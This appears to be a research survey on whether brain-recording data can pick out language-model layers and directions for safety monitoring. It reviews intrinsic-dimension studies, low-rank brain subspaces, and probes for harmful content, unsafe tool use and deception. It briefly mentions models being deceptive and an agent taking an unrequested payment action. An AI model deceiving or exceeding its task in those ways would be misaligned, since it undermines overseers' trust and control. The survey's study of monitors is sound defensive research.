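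Across the layers of the language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and encoding score was 0.88 for fMRI and 0.83 for ECoG. For the speech models, it was 0.72 and 0.43. The relationship was weaker in some individual models, such as Pythia-160M, where the fMRI correlation was 0.33 and not significant. In Whisper, surprisal and intrinsic dimension both correlated almost perfectly with the fMRI scores (−0.98 and 0.97), so the Whisper results fit both explanations about equally well.

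Intrinsic dimension and surprisal both change with depth, so the researchers also put them into one regression:

encoding score = b₁ × surprisal + b₂ × intrinsic dimension + an adjustment for each model

The regression used standard deviations as the unit for all three quantities. For fMRI, b₂ was 0.63 and b₁ was about zero, so surprisal explained nothing once the regression accounted for intrinsic dimension. For ECoG, b₂ was 0.97 and b₁ was 0.26, both significant. But the positive b₁ means that, at a given intrinsic dimension, layers that predicted the next word worse had higher encoding scores. That is the opposite of what we would expect if models matched the brain because both predict the next word.

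Intrinsic dimension and encoding score also rose together as Pythia-6.9B trained. Across eight saved versions of the model, from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps, their correlation was 0.96 for fMRI and 0.64 for ECoG. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because nearly everything about a language model improves during training, including its next-word prediction. A more informative result is that the layer with the highest intrinsic dimension changed during training and settled close to the layers that best predicted the brain, so the match is not a fixed result of the architecture.

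Dimension does not always follow the encoding scores. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension that counts only straight directions, correlated with fMRI scores at 0.82 or more in the three OPT models but at −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B. In the multilingual BERT model that Yang and colleagues studied, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 (83% of depth), later than the encoding scores, and surprisal didn't follow the scores either. But there was little for either quantity to explain, since average scores stayed below 0.04 in every large brain network and most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in most regions. The model also saw only one sentence at a time.

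### Does high dimension cause the match?

Intrinsic dimension could cause good brain prediction or only correlate with it. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* lists a geometric artefact as one possible explanation for the middle-layer peak. In that case, a regression may predict brain activity better from middle-layer activations because they vary in more directions, whatever those directions mean.

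Cheng and colleagues used random features to test whether high intrinsic dimension is enough to predict brain activity well. They gave each word an arbitrary vector and passed it through random wave functions, which can produce features that have high intrinsic dimension but contain no information about meaning or context. Encoding scores rose with the dimension of these features but levelled off at about 0.04, even when the intrinsic dimension was above 150. The best layers of the real models scored above 0.1 with a lower intrinsic dimension, so high dimension alone is not enough. The test does not show whether higher dimension helps when the features are meaningful.

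In the other experiment, the researchers trained WavLM base-plus, up to layer 9 of 12, to predict each participant's fMRI responses. Layer 9's encoding score rose, as intended, and so did its intrinsic dimension and its semantic content, measured by how well a regression could recover a standard vector for the word being spoken. The result suggests that brain responses contain information about meaning that the speech model hadn't fully learned, and that learning it also raised the intrinsic dimension.

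However, WavLM base-plus was an unusual model to test. It was the only one of the nine whose intrinsic dimension did not correlate significantly with encoding score for either kind of recording (−0.14 for fMRI and 0.21 for ECoG). The researchers found that its encoding scores came mainly from low-level similarity to the auditory cortex, which processes sound. It therefore had a lot of room to gain semantic content. A language model trained on text already has much more semantic content, so the same training might change it less.

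A control experiment in the appendix further weakens the case for intrinsic dimension. The researchers trained the same WavLM layer to match the activations of Llama-3-8B, Meta's language model, for the same stories. The encoding score rose but the intrinsic dimension didn't, so better brain prediction doesn't require a higher intrinsic dimension. Semantic content rose in both experiments. The control also matters for anyone hoping to use brain data in a monitor, because training on Llama's activations increased WavLM's semantic content without any brain recordings.

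"Semantic content" has a narrow meaning in these experiments. For the speech models, it means the identity and general meaning of single words. For the language models, the researchers trained probes to detect two swapped words, a noun replaced with a random one, and two clauses in the wrong order. The probes performed best near the peak in intrinsic dimension, but none of these tasks involves judging whether a statement is true or a request is harmful.

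### Building features, then choosing a token

*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) combines these observations into a two-phase account. A model's layers share the same architecture, training data and training goal, but differ in their distance from the input and output. In the first phase, each layer combines words into more complex features, and the intrinsic dimension and encoding score both rise. In the second, the training goal puts more pressure on each successive layer to settle on the next token, so the layers discard or compress features that don't help predict it, and both measures fall.

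Suppose a story reads "The nurse handed the letter to the". The model's middle layers might represent the nurse, the letter, the act of giving and the tone of the scene. The model must then rank possible next words, such as "patient" and "doctor", and the tone matters for this only as far as it changes the ranking.

In OPT-1.3B, the change was visible at layer 17 of 24 (71%), where the fMRI score peaked and surprisal began to drop sharply. The layers before the peak in intrinsic dimension also resembled one another more than they resembled the layers after it. The change was more gradual in Pythia.

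Cheng and Antonello also noticed that the best layer for predicting the brain moves earlier as models become larger and train for longer. They suggest that such models need fewer layers for the first phase. If so, this could explain the trend towards earlier peaks in the ECoG comparison of model sizes, and a fixed rule such as monitoring the layer at 50% of depth may not suit new models.

Whisper's encoder passes features to a separate decoder, which produces the text, so the encoder's last layer doesn't have to choose a single word. If the two-phase account is right, that layer should still carry general features, and it was the best layer at predicting fMRI responses.

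The evidence for this account is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Antonello is an author of the feature-discovery paper and of both studies relating encoding scores to intrinsic dimension, and those two studies use fMRI scans of the same three people. Lepori and colleagues provide some separate support. They split Gemma's activations into sets of features, from the most general to increasingly specific, and found that the general features explained brain responses best. This fits the idea that brains and models share broad features of language, but it doesn't show that later layers lose them.

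### Short and long context

Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2025), in *Intermediate Layers of LLMs Align Best With the Brain*, proposed more specifically that the middle layers predict the brain better because they keep details from nearby words while also using information from much further back. Their study used fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, and five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: three transformers, one state-space model (a different design for processing long sequences) and one hybrid.

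The researchers gave each model between 1 and 640 words of context for every word in the chapter. With more than one word of context, the middle layers predicted the brain significantly better than the early or late layers. The middle layers' scores also kept rising as the context grew. Their advantage was not significant when the model saw each word by itself, so it seems to depend on how a model combines words.

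Proietti and colleagues compared activations computed with 5 and 640 words of context to find out what the late layers lacked. They split the explained brain activity into three parts: that explained only by the short-context activations, only by the long-context activations, and by both. If a layer kept all the local detail when given a long context, the short-context activations would add nothing. They added the largest share in the late layers, which suggests that these layers had lost some local detail. The middle layers had the largest share explained only by the long-context activations.

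This explanation is compatible with the two-phase account. Late layers could lose details of recent words because those details no longer help to choose the next token. But the study reports shares of explained activity for groups of layers, and its data come from eight people reading one chapter, with average correlations of only about 0.04 to 0.08. It also doesn't test context balance against intrinsic dimension, so the two could be different measurements of the same process.

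### The advantage extends beyond brains

If the middle layers hold more general features, they should also do better on tasks unrelated to the brain. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones or ranking them by relevance, using embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole text. The embeddings came from every layer of several transformers and a state-space model. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

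Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*, an earlier version of the work, gives average scores for three models:

| Model | Last layer | Best layer | Tasks where the last layer was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM2Vec 8B (transformer) | 64.7% | 66.8% | 100% |
| Pythia 410M (transformer) | 49.8% | 53.3% | 96.6% |
| Mamba 130M (state-space model) | 46.9% | 50.9% | 100% |

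The last column is weak evidence that middle layers are better. Pythia 410M has 24 layers, so if they were all equally good and differed only by independent noise, some other layer would beat the last one on an average of 23 in 24 tasks, or 96%. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores also exaggerates the improvement. The curves of score against depth in *Layer by Layer* are stronger evidence because they peak around mid-depth in models with different designs.

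The same study offers a test of the idea that the last layers specialise in producing the output. In four image models that do not predict an image piece by piece (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy at classifying images rose layer by layer to the last. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image much as a language model predicts the next token, was most accurate in its intermediate layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that training a model to predict the next piece produces the middle peak. This can't be the only cause, though, because BERT learns to fill in missing words, and its middle layers still predicted brain activity best in the study by Yang and colleagues.

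One measurement by Skean and colleagues seems to conflict with the peak in intrinsic dimension. In Pythia, the middle layers had the lowest prompt entropy, a measure of how widely the tokens of one text spread out in the activation space. They interpret this as compression, whereas Cheng and colleagues describe the middle layers as the richest. Both descriptions can be true, because prompt entropy compares tokens within a text and intrinsic dimension compares different texts. A layer could make the tokens of one story more alike while representing the differences between stories in more detail. However, no one has shown that this happens, and calling a layer "rich" or "compressed" is useful only if the measure is also stated.

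### Cheaper ways to choose a layer

A brain score can hint at which layer to monitor, but it is only one indicator of this general advantage, and it takes a lot of data and computing to obtain. Cheng and colleagues' encoding models required about 60 hours of scans and roughly 1,000 hours of computing on 128-core machines. Computing intrinsic dimension took a few hours per language model and required only unlabelled text. In the language models they tested, it would have located the layer that best predicts fMRI to within four layers.

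Skean and colleagues tested other indicators that need no labels. One, DiME, makes two slightly corrupted copies of each text, for example by swapping characters, and measures whether a layer represents the two copies as more alike than random pairs. Of the measures they compared in Pythia 410M, DiME was most strongly related to performance on the embedding tasks.

All of these indicators measure general usefulness, and a layer that sorts texts well by topic may not be the best one for detecting a dangerous request or a lie. Engineers with labelled examples can compare probes at different layers directly, as McKenzie and colleagues did. A brain score would add to that comparison only if it identified a layer where probes keep working on cases missing from the labelled examples. None of these experiments tested whether it does.

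## What does brain data pick out inside a layer, and can it be used to read model states?

A few dozen directions in a layer can predict brain activity as well as all its thousands of activations. These directions carry more than their share of information about where a word falls in its sentence and how uncertain the next word is. A researcher has also used brain data to build directions that track word frequency and parts of speech in small language models. These studies did not test whether such directions can reveal a lie or a dangerous request.

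This gap matters mainly for a detector built from brain recordings, because an ordinary probe would still have access to the whole layer, even if the layer were chosen for how well it predicts brain activity.

### Finding the brain-predictive subspace

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, measured how many directions it takes to predict brain activity. They used three sets of recordings: ECoG from nine people who heard a 30-minute podcast, electrodes deep in the brains of three people who watched the film *Cars 2*, and fMRI scans of eight people who listened to stories. They tested five trained models (GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa Large, a relative of BERT) and an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. They took activations at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth.

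An ordinary encoding model gives every electrode or voxel its own list of weights. Reduced-rank regression makes all of them share a small number of directions. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a ridge regression from the activations X to the recordings Y at all sites together. The predicted activity is Ŷ = XW, where W holds one column of weights for each site.
2. Find the k patterns across sites that account for most of the predicted activity. Call them Vₖ.
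3. Convert the patterns into directions in the layer's activations: Aₖ = WVₖ.
4. Keep only the part of the activations that lies along those k directions, fit a new encoding model to it, and test that model on held-out recordings.

Suppose 1,000 electrodes all responded to some mixture of word length and emotion. W would have 1,000 columns, but two directions would be enough to predict every electrode.

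Paris and Finn repeated the procedure with increasing k until the score stopped improving. Between 1% and 3% of the original dimensions recovered the full encoding score, or about 40 to 120 directions in a layer with 4,096 activations. For the podcast, the average was 20 directions. The compressed encoding models often predicted held-out activity better than the full ones, probably because they had fewer irrelevant directions that could fit noise.

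For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most and ignores the brain data. PCA generally needed hundreds of directions to do as well.

The exact percentage depends on what counts as full recovery. Paris and Finn required 99% of the best score at several points in the distribution of sites, from worst predicted to best. They ignored any point where the correlation never rose above 0.005. Without this cutoff, the estimate grew by about 1,000 dimensions for some layers, but correlations that low are close to noise.

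The subspace was small at every depth they tested, so its size doesn't explain why middle layers predict the brain best. Its size also may not measure how much the brain and the model have in common. Paris and Finn note that coarse recordings may contain only a few dozen dimensions of usable signal. If so, better recordings of the same people could pick out more of the layer.

### Does the subspace carry over to other people and recordings?

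A detector built from one group's brain data would be little use if the directions were specific to that group. To test this, Paris and Finn left out one participant at a time, learned the directions from the others, and then fitted new weights on those directions to the left-out person's recordings. A few dozen directions again came close to the best score. For the podcast and fMRI data, directions learned without that person's data were about as efficient as directions learned with it. For *Cars 2*, the gap between the two was larger.

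Transfer between datasets was weaker. Directions learned on one dataset needed more dimensions to predict another, but still did better than PCA directions transferred the same way. Part of the loss seems to come from the text, because the brain-predictive directions tended to transfer poorly between the same sets of stimuli as the PCA directions did (a correlation of 0.58).

This is a reason for caution about monitoring a chatbot with such directions, because its conversations, code and tool calls probably differ from podcast stories more than the stories differ from film dialogue.

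### Which information do the directions carry?

Paris and Finn tried to decode more than 30 properties of each word from the brain-predictive subspace and from a PCA subspace of the same size. The properties ranged from word length and part of speech to emotional tone. For example, when the subspaces had few dimensions, the word's position in its sentence and GPT-2's uncertainty about the next word were easier to decode from the brain-predictive subspace in all three datasets. A word's concreteness (how tangible its meaning is) was easier to decode from that subspace only in the fMRI data.

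The overall pattern of favoured properties depended on the recording method. It was similar in the two electrode datasets (correlation 0.70), but neither electrode pattern resembled the fMRI pattern (correlations −0.11 and −0.12). A detector built from fMRI data would therefore pick up somewhat different information from one built from electrode data.

Sentence position is also one of the simple features that Hadidi and colleagues found could account for much of GPT-2 XL's success. Results from the untrained GPT-2 also suggest that simple features matter. At 25% of depth, it predicted about 317,000 voxels above chance in the fMRI data, compared with about 343,000 for the trained GPT-2. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but it still gives different numbers to different words and positions. Training made a clearer difference in the podcast data, where the untrained model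 predicted 197 electrodes and the trained one predicted 435. All of these figures count sites that passed a lenient test and don't measure how well each model predicted them.

A property can also be easy to decode without driving the prediction. Even the loudness of the speech was easier to decode from the brain-predictive subspace, although the models received only transcripts. Paris and Finn think the subspace keeps features of language that correlate with loudness, and that these features help predict how a listener responds to sound.

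Two studies of sparse autoencoders suggest that brain data also pick out richer content. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Lepori and colleagues found that about 18 of roughly 32,000 features per voxel predicted responses about as well as the original activations did. Their regressions often selected features for people, emotions, failure and consequences, but also some that track only how many tokens a sentence has.

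In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, the features that GPT-4 and human annotators labeled as semantic recovered 94% of the peak encoding score on their own. These features include emotional ones, such as one that responds to "terrified of the dark", and social ones, such as one that responds to "she believed that he".

Lepori and colleagues conclude that brains match a model's most general features. This is compatible with the mismatch between brain-predictive and PCA directions, because a brain-predictive direction can be a mixture of several hundred high-variance PCA directions. Reproducing it then requires all of them, even though it lies in the most variable part of the layer.

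### How much of a safety signal would survive?

None of the properties that Paris and Finn decoded concerns safety, so the overlap between the brain-predictive subspace and the directions a monitor needs is unknown.

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and a brain-predictive subspace with 3% as many dimensions, or 123. Suppose also that honest and deceptive answers differ along one direction, the noise is equal in all directions, and the two groups' average scores are 3 standard deviations apart. A probe on the whole layer would have an AUROC of about 0.98.

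If the honesty direction were random with respect to the brain data, the subspace would keep on average 3% of its squared length, and so √0.03, or 17%, of its length. The separation would fall to 3 × 0.17 = 0.52 standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores,

AUROC = Φ(separation / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. This gives about 0.64. The table shows the same calculation for greater overlaps.

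| Share of squared length kept | Separation | AUROC | Deceptive answers caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (whole layer) | 3.00 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 50% | 2.12 | 0.93 | 42% |
| 25% | 1.50 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 3% (random direction) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 4% |

Even a subspace that kept half of the squared length would miss many of the cases that a full probe catches.

Real safety directions need not be random, however, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the brain-predictive and honesty directions lay within the same 500 dimensions, a 123-dimensional brain-predictive subspace would keep about 25% of an honesty direction's squared length by chance. Brain-predictive features for emotion, failure and consequences might also help to detect harmful content or unsafe tool use. Honesty is harder to monitor this way, because a feature that tracks what a character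 in a story believes may not track whether the model represents its own answer as true.

The overlap could also be lower than chance, because a model's record of whether it is hiding something may have no counterpart in the mind of someone listening to a podcast.

### Measuring the overlap

Researchers could measure the overlap without scanning anyone. Paris and Finn used public recordings and published their code, and Llama 3 8B is an open model for which engineers can train safety probes. Starting from one of its layers, they could train the same deception probe on

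- all activations
- the brain-predictive subspace
- random and PCA subspaces of the same size
- a subspace of the same size chosen to predict word frequency, sentence position and next-word uncertainty
- the activations with the brain-predictive subspace removed.

If the brain-predictive subspace worked better than other small subspaces for detecting deception, the brain recordings would have helped identify a useful part of the layer. If removing that subspace barely reduced the probe's performance, the rest of the layer would contain enough of the signal without it.

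The test cases would need matched topics and wording. Otherwise, deceptive answers might be longer or use rarer words, and a probe could detect them through those properties, which stand out in brain data.

High accuracy alone would not justify restricting a probe to the subspace, because a probe on the whole layer can learn to use the same directions, and any others that help, if it has enough labelled examples. Restricting the probe could help when labels are scarce or when the conversations differ from those in training, because the probe would have fewer accidental patterns to fit. The most informative comparison would therefore test both probes on kinds of deception missing from the training data.

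### Reading and steering along brain-derived axes

Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, used brain data to define individual directions, which goes further than measuring a subspace. The data are MEG recordings from a Chinese-language dataset in which 12 people listened to 60 stories.

The brain measure was the phase-locking value, which indicates how steadily the rhythms at two sensors keep in step:

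PLV = | average of e^(i(φ₁ − φ₂)) |

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the phases of the two signals. The value is 1 if the difference between them stays constant and near 0 if it varies at random. Andric computed it between pairs of sensors in two-second windows, using rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles per second, and compressed the results to 128 numbers per window.

Andric next built a word atlas, a table that gives each word a typical brain pattern. Because MEG data are noisy, he averaged predicted patterns for each word rather than measured ones. The predictions came from a ridge regression on the word's frequency, its part of speech, and how much a GPT model's embedding changed. Andric then extracted 20 axes from the atlas with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources in mixed signals. He labeled the four main axes by comparing them with word lists and automatic language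 tags.

Finally, Andric trained a linear regression, called an adapter, to predict a word's position on each axis from a language model's activations. The adapter is used to read the model's states and has the same form as a linear probe. For steering, Andric added the adapter's weights for one axis to the model's activations while it generated text. The table shows results for TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, and Qwen2-0.5B. The steering effects come from TinyLlama's layer 11 of 22 (50% of depth). Each effect is the difference between text generated with positive and negative steering, measured in standard deviations by the adapter itself.

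| Axis | Reading, TinyLlama (correlation) | Reading, Qwen2-0.5B (correlation) | Steering effect, TinyLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| Noun or verb | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Word frequency | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Function or content word | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The adapters work on words left out of their training, but this is weaker evidence for brain-based reading than it appears. Because the atlas holds predictions, the differences between words in it come almost entirely from the three text features, and the brain recordings only determine how those features combine. When Andric rebuilt the atlas from frequency and part of speech alone, to test whether the GPT feature had created the four axes, the new axes correlated at 0.82 to 0.95 with the originals. This makes it unlikely that the GPT feature created them, but it also shows that two ordinary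 text labels can reproduce most of their structure.

Removing word frequency from the regression had the opposite result, lowering the correlation for the frequency axis to 0.19. Andric calls this a supervised axis because its label was used to build it. Removing part of speech likewise made the axes for nouns, verbs and function words unrecognizable. The evidence for independence is strongest for the animacy axis, which still separated animate from inanimate words after controls for frequency, surprisal and word length.

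Andric reports no run with shuffled brain recordings. If shuffled recordings produced similar axes, the brain data would have contributed little.

### How do brain axes compare with text-based directions?

The study's most useful baselines are directions made without brain data. Andric steered the same TinyLlama layer with three of them: a text probe for word frequency, a random direction, and Activation Addition (ActAdd), which here uses the average difference in activations between the 50 most and 50 least frequent words. The next table shows how each affected word frequency in the generated text and perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is.

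| Steering direction | Change in word frequency | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Brain axis | 0.92 | −0.22 |
| ActAdd | 1.67 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Text probe | −0.30 | 0.45 |
| Random direction | −0.02 | not reported |

ActAdd changed word frequency nearly twice as much as the brain axis did. But the brain axis made the text less surprising, while the text probe moved frequency the wrong way and made the text more surprising. Andric suggests that brain data may act as a filter that isolates the directions the model actually uses. There isn't much evidence for this, because the brain axis had word frequency built into it and beat only one probe, which performed poorly.

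The steering results also varied between models. The frequency axis had no effect in GPT-2, while the function-word axis had some effect in all three models. For Qwen2-0.5B and GPT-2, the reported effects come from layers selected separately for each axis, which tends to make the effects look larger. In TinyLlama, all four effects were weaker at layer 20 (91% of depth) than at layer 11, but a change that late has fewer layers left to act through.

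A monitor only has to read a model's states, so steering is the wrong test for it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) explains that a property can be easy to read but hard to steer, and in Andric's results the animacy axis was the easiest to read but had the weakest steering effect. The relevant test is whether a brain axis detects something more accurately, or on more kinds of text, than a probe trained on labels. Andric's study doesn't include that test, and its axes would at best show what sort of words the model is using.

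### Models trained to predict the brain badly

Researchers can also test what brain-predictive information does by removing it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. They used fMRI scans of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter and six people reading 11 stories from a radio show.

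Their training combined two goals:

loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

A small added network learned to predict the scans from the model's activations. Training reversed the sign of that network's learning signal before passing it to the rest of the model, so the model learned to make the scans harder to predict even as the added network got better at predicting them. For comparison, Merlin and Toneva trained "brain-preserving" models the same way but with the scans in shuffled order, so there was no real link to remove.

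They then trained probes on the models' activations for more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. Averaged over models and recordings, probes did better on the brain-preserving models significantly more often. The differences were significant for BERT and Llama but just short of significance for GPT-2 on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 on the radio stories, the training removed less brain-related information and the results were inconsistent.

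Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These brain-tuned models beat the brain-preserving ones in every setting but did not always beat the original models. Part of their advantage over the brain-preserving models may therefore come from damage that the brain-preserving training caused.

They conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but there may be a simpler explanation. The real scans correlate with many properties of the text, such as topic, word length and sentence position, so a model trained to hide the scans' content must also hide some of those properties. Training with shuffled scans doesn't consistently push the model to do this. A stricter control would train a model to hide a signal that predicts the text equally well but comes from another language model. If that harmed linguistic competence just as much, the effect would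 not be specific to brain data.

The results have little bearing on safety. The benchmark covers features of language such as whether a verb agrees with its subject, what role a noun plays and whether a sentence contains a negation. It does not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or tells the truth. Poorer grammar could make a model either less safe or less capable of harm. Merlin and Toneva measured brain prediction from the last layer, so their experiment does not show whether middle layers are better to monitor.

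Researchers could still use the models to measure the overlap by training deception probes on the brain-misaligned and brain-preserving versions. If the probes did much worse on the brain-misaligned versions, and the stricter control did not explain the drop, some of the information the probes need would also predict brain activity.

### The case for recording hidden human states

The strongest argument for using brain data in safety work concerns recordings other than those of people listening to stories. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of how neuroscience might help make AI safer, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) argue that brain recordings could capture states that behaviour hides, such as intent, malice, duplicity, sycophancy and judgements of trust. These cases depend on whether a person's inner state matches what they do, so a label based only on their words could be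 wrong.

They make this argument for one of the eight proposals they evaluate, training AI systems on brain data so that the systems imitate how people reach decisions as well as the decisions themselves. This differs from both ways of using brain data in a monitor, but the same recordings could in principle supply targets for a detector if they captured a state such as duplicity and a model had something similar.

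Mineault and colleagues cite early gains from brain-tuned speech models, but they found no clear demonstration that training on brain data helps with a problem directly relevant to safety. Because the signals are so noisy, they recommend recording at least tens of hours per person, and ideally hundreds.

Brain data would also have to offer something that ordinary behaviour doesn't. According to the estimates they cite, speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, while the best text decoding from fMRI in their survey reached about 7. They therefore think brain data could be worthwhile when people can't reveal the information through behaviour, or when brain data costs less per bit to record.

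Scans of people listening to speech are also poorly suited to monitoring a model for deception, because they can't mark a convincing lie. A listener who believes a podcast guest's lie will respond much as they would to a true statement. Researchers would have to scan the person telling the lie. But in an experiment they would usually know which statements were false, and could train an ordinary probe with those labels. The scans would need to add something more, such as how strongly the person intended to mislead.

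It would also be hard to connect the liar's brain activity to a language model. Researchers fit encoding models by giving the language model the same words that the person heard or read. But a language model that reads someone else's lie may not be in the same state as one that tells a lie. Researchers would need evidence that a direction fitted while the model reads lies also works when the model itself is deceptive.

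The roadmap cites one attempt to train on brain data about moral decisions. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) used scans of people judging descriptions of moral, immoral and neutral actions. They trained four BERT-type models on the scans, on ETHICS (a benchmark of moral judgements) or on both.

Adding the scans did not consistently improve accuracy on ETHICS, and none of the training significantly improved the models' prediction of brain activity. For the largest model, the average encoding score was 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both sources. The null result may reflect too little data, as Mineault and colleagues suggest. A bigger problem for reading moral content through brain data is that, in the study's control comparison, the models predicted activity in regions associated with moral reasoning and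 understanding other minds no better than in regions associated with vision.

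## Do middle layers carry the information safety monitors need?

Linear probes on middle layers can detect harmful text, unsafe agent actions and instructed deception. But many other layers often work nearly as well, and for prompt injection the best layer can be almost anywhere in the model. Combining layers, or training on examples that resemble the test cases, has improved detection more than moving a probe from the last layer to the middle.

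### Harmful content

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful content at every layer of Qwen3-4B, an open 36-layer model from Alibaba. They used seven public datasets containing about 237,000 prompts and responses labeled harmful or safe. They trained each probe on its layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens in each text.

They report F1, which combines two rates:

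F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the probe flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The reported score, macro-F1, is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for safe texts. Random guessing on balanced data scores about 50%.

Probes on the middle layers scored highest, peaking at about 79%. The paper plots the last layer's lower score but doesn't state it. The guard model Qwen3Guard-4B, a text classifier built from the same Qwen3-4B, scored 83.4% on this task, about 4 points above the best single-layer probe.

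Combining layers reversed that result. The researchers' detector, SIREN, works in four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on each layer, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Keep the activations with the largest weights, until they make up 60% to 90% of the layer's total weight.
3. Multiply each layer's remaining activations by a number from 0 for the worst-scoring layer to 1 for the best.
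4. Join the activations from all layers into one list and train a small neural network to classify it.

On Qwen3-4B, SIREN scored 86.7%, about 8 points above the best single layer and 3 above the guard model. On the other three models, it scored between 85.6% and 86.3%, compared with 70.7% to 81.7% for guard models built from them. The comparison favours SIREN somewhat, because the researchers trained it on the training portions of the seven datasets but tested the guard models as released. But SIREN also beat the guard models on a set of reasoning traces that wasn't in its training data.

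### Unsafe tool use

An agent can cause harm without writing anything harmful. For example, an agent asked to review an invoice might instead pay the right amount to the right vendor. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studies this kind of unsafe tool use alongside harmful content. It uses trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's messages, tool calls and results.

They first built 180 matched pairs in which every message and the agent's final action were identical. Only the description of the tool the agent called differed. In one pair, an agent logs in to Twitter for a user. The safe version of the login tool has parameters named "username" and "password", each with a description. In the unsafe version, the parameters are named "u" and "p" and have no descriptions, so nothing in the tool's description shows which one takes the password.

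The researchers measured rank accuracy, which is how often the unsafe member of a pair gets the higher score (chance is 0.5). For three guard models, they used the difference between the logits for "unsafe" and "safe" as the score, and all three were at chance or below. The same models had rank accuracies above 0.7 on 258 pairs that differed in harmful content.

They then looked for the distinction inside the models. At each layer, they computed

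v = average of h over unsafe trajectories − average of h over safe trajectories

where h is the activation vector at the last token, and scored new pairs by v · h. Rank accuracy on the tool-use pairs reached 0.94 inside the guard models and 0.98 inside general-purpose models. It peaked in intermediate layers and declined towards the last one, from which a guard model generates its label.

A control experiment, which made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, makes the result more convincing. In Qwen3-4B, rank accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.54, so the direction responds to the description of the tool in use, not to any badly described tool. But it could still be a narrow signal for "this tool has unclear parameters", which guard models are unlikely to have learned to call unsafe. The label also marks a hazard, not an actual failure, because no one ran the tools again after the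 edit.

### Two directions for two kinds of harm

The directions for unsafe tool use and harmful content were nearly perpendicular through most layers of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine similarity near 0 (identical directions have a similarity of 1). Noisy estimates could also produce this result, so Jiao and Anderson estimated each direction separately from two halves of its pairs. The two estimates agreed, with similarities of up to 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. In all three guard models, a direction fitted to one kind of harm was worse at ranking pairs of the other kind.

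The tool-use and harmful-content pairs came from different benchmarks, which might have made the directions look more distinct than they are. The researchers therefore ran another test within a single benchmark, where they removed the direction that separates all unsafe examples from benign ones and trained a new probe for each kind of harm. The probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of harm and 0.30 to 0.37 on the other.

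The scores below 0.5 are weaker evidence than they seem. Removing the average difference between unsafe and benign examples necessarily leaves the rest of the two harms' average differences pointing in opposite directions, so a probe for one harm would tend to rank the other backwards even if the two were fairly similar to begin with. The near-zero similarity between the original directions is better evidence.

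If the two directions are distinct, a layer could be good for detecting harmful content but mediocre for detecting unsafe tool use. A brain score therefore could not track a layer's safety information as a single quantity.

### From matched pairs to a working detector

Jiao and Anderson's detector, TACIT, runs a trajectory through an unmodified language model and classifies it from the model's activations. They trained it on six benchmarks and chose the layer using data separate from the test set. The best single layer was layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-4B (61% of depth) and layer 16 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B (50%).

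On the validation data for Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 was 80.9% at layer 22 and 79.0% at the last layer. The study gives no interval for this 1.9-point gap, but the 95% interval for the probe's average test score extends 1.9 points either way. The last layer is therefore at most slightly worse.

The table compares TACIT on Qwen3-4B with AgentDoG-4B, the best guard model tested. The last two columns show results when training excludes the benchmark being tested. All figures are macro-F1 in percent.

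| Benchmark | AgentDoG-4B | TACIT, one layer | TACIT, several layers | One layer, benchmark left out | Several layers, benchmark left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 92.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 | 85.4 | 89.4 |
| TraceSafe | 44.7 | 77.5 | 86.5 | 41.7 | 48.3 |
| ATBench | 63.3 | 93.5 | 94.5 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| ASSEBench | 81.4 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 73.5 | 84.3 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 43.3 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |
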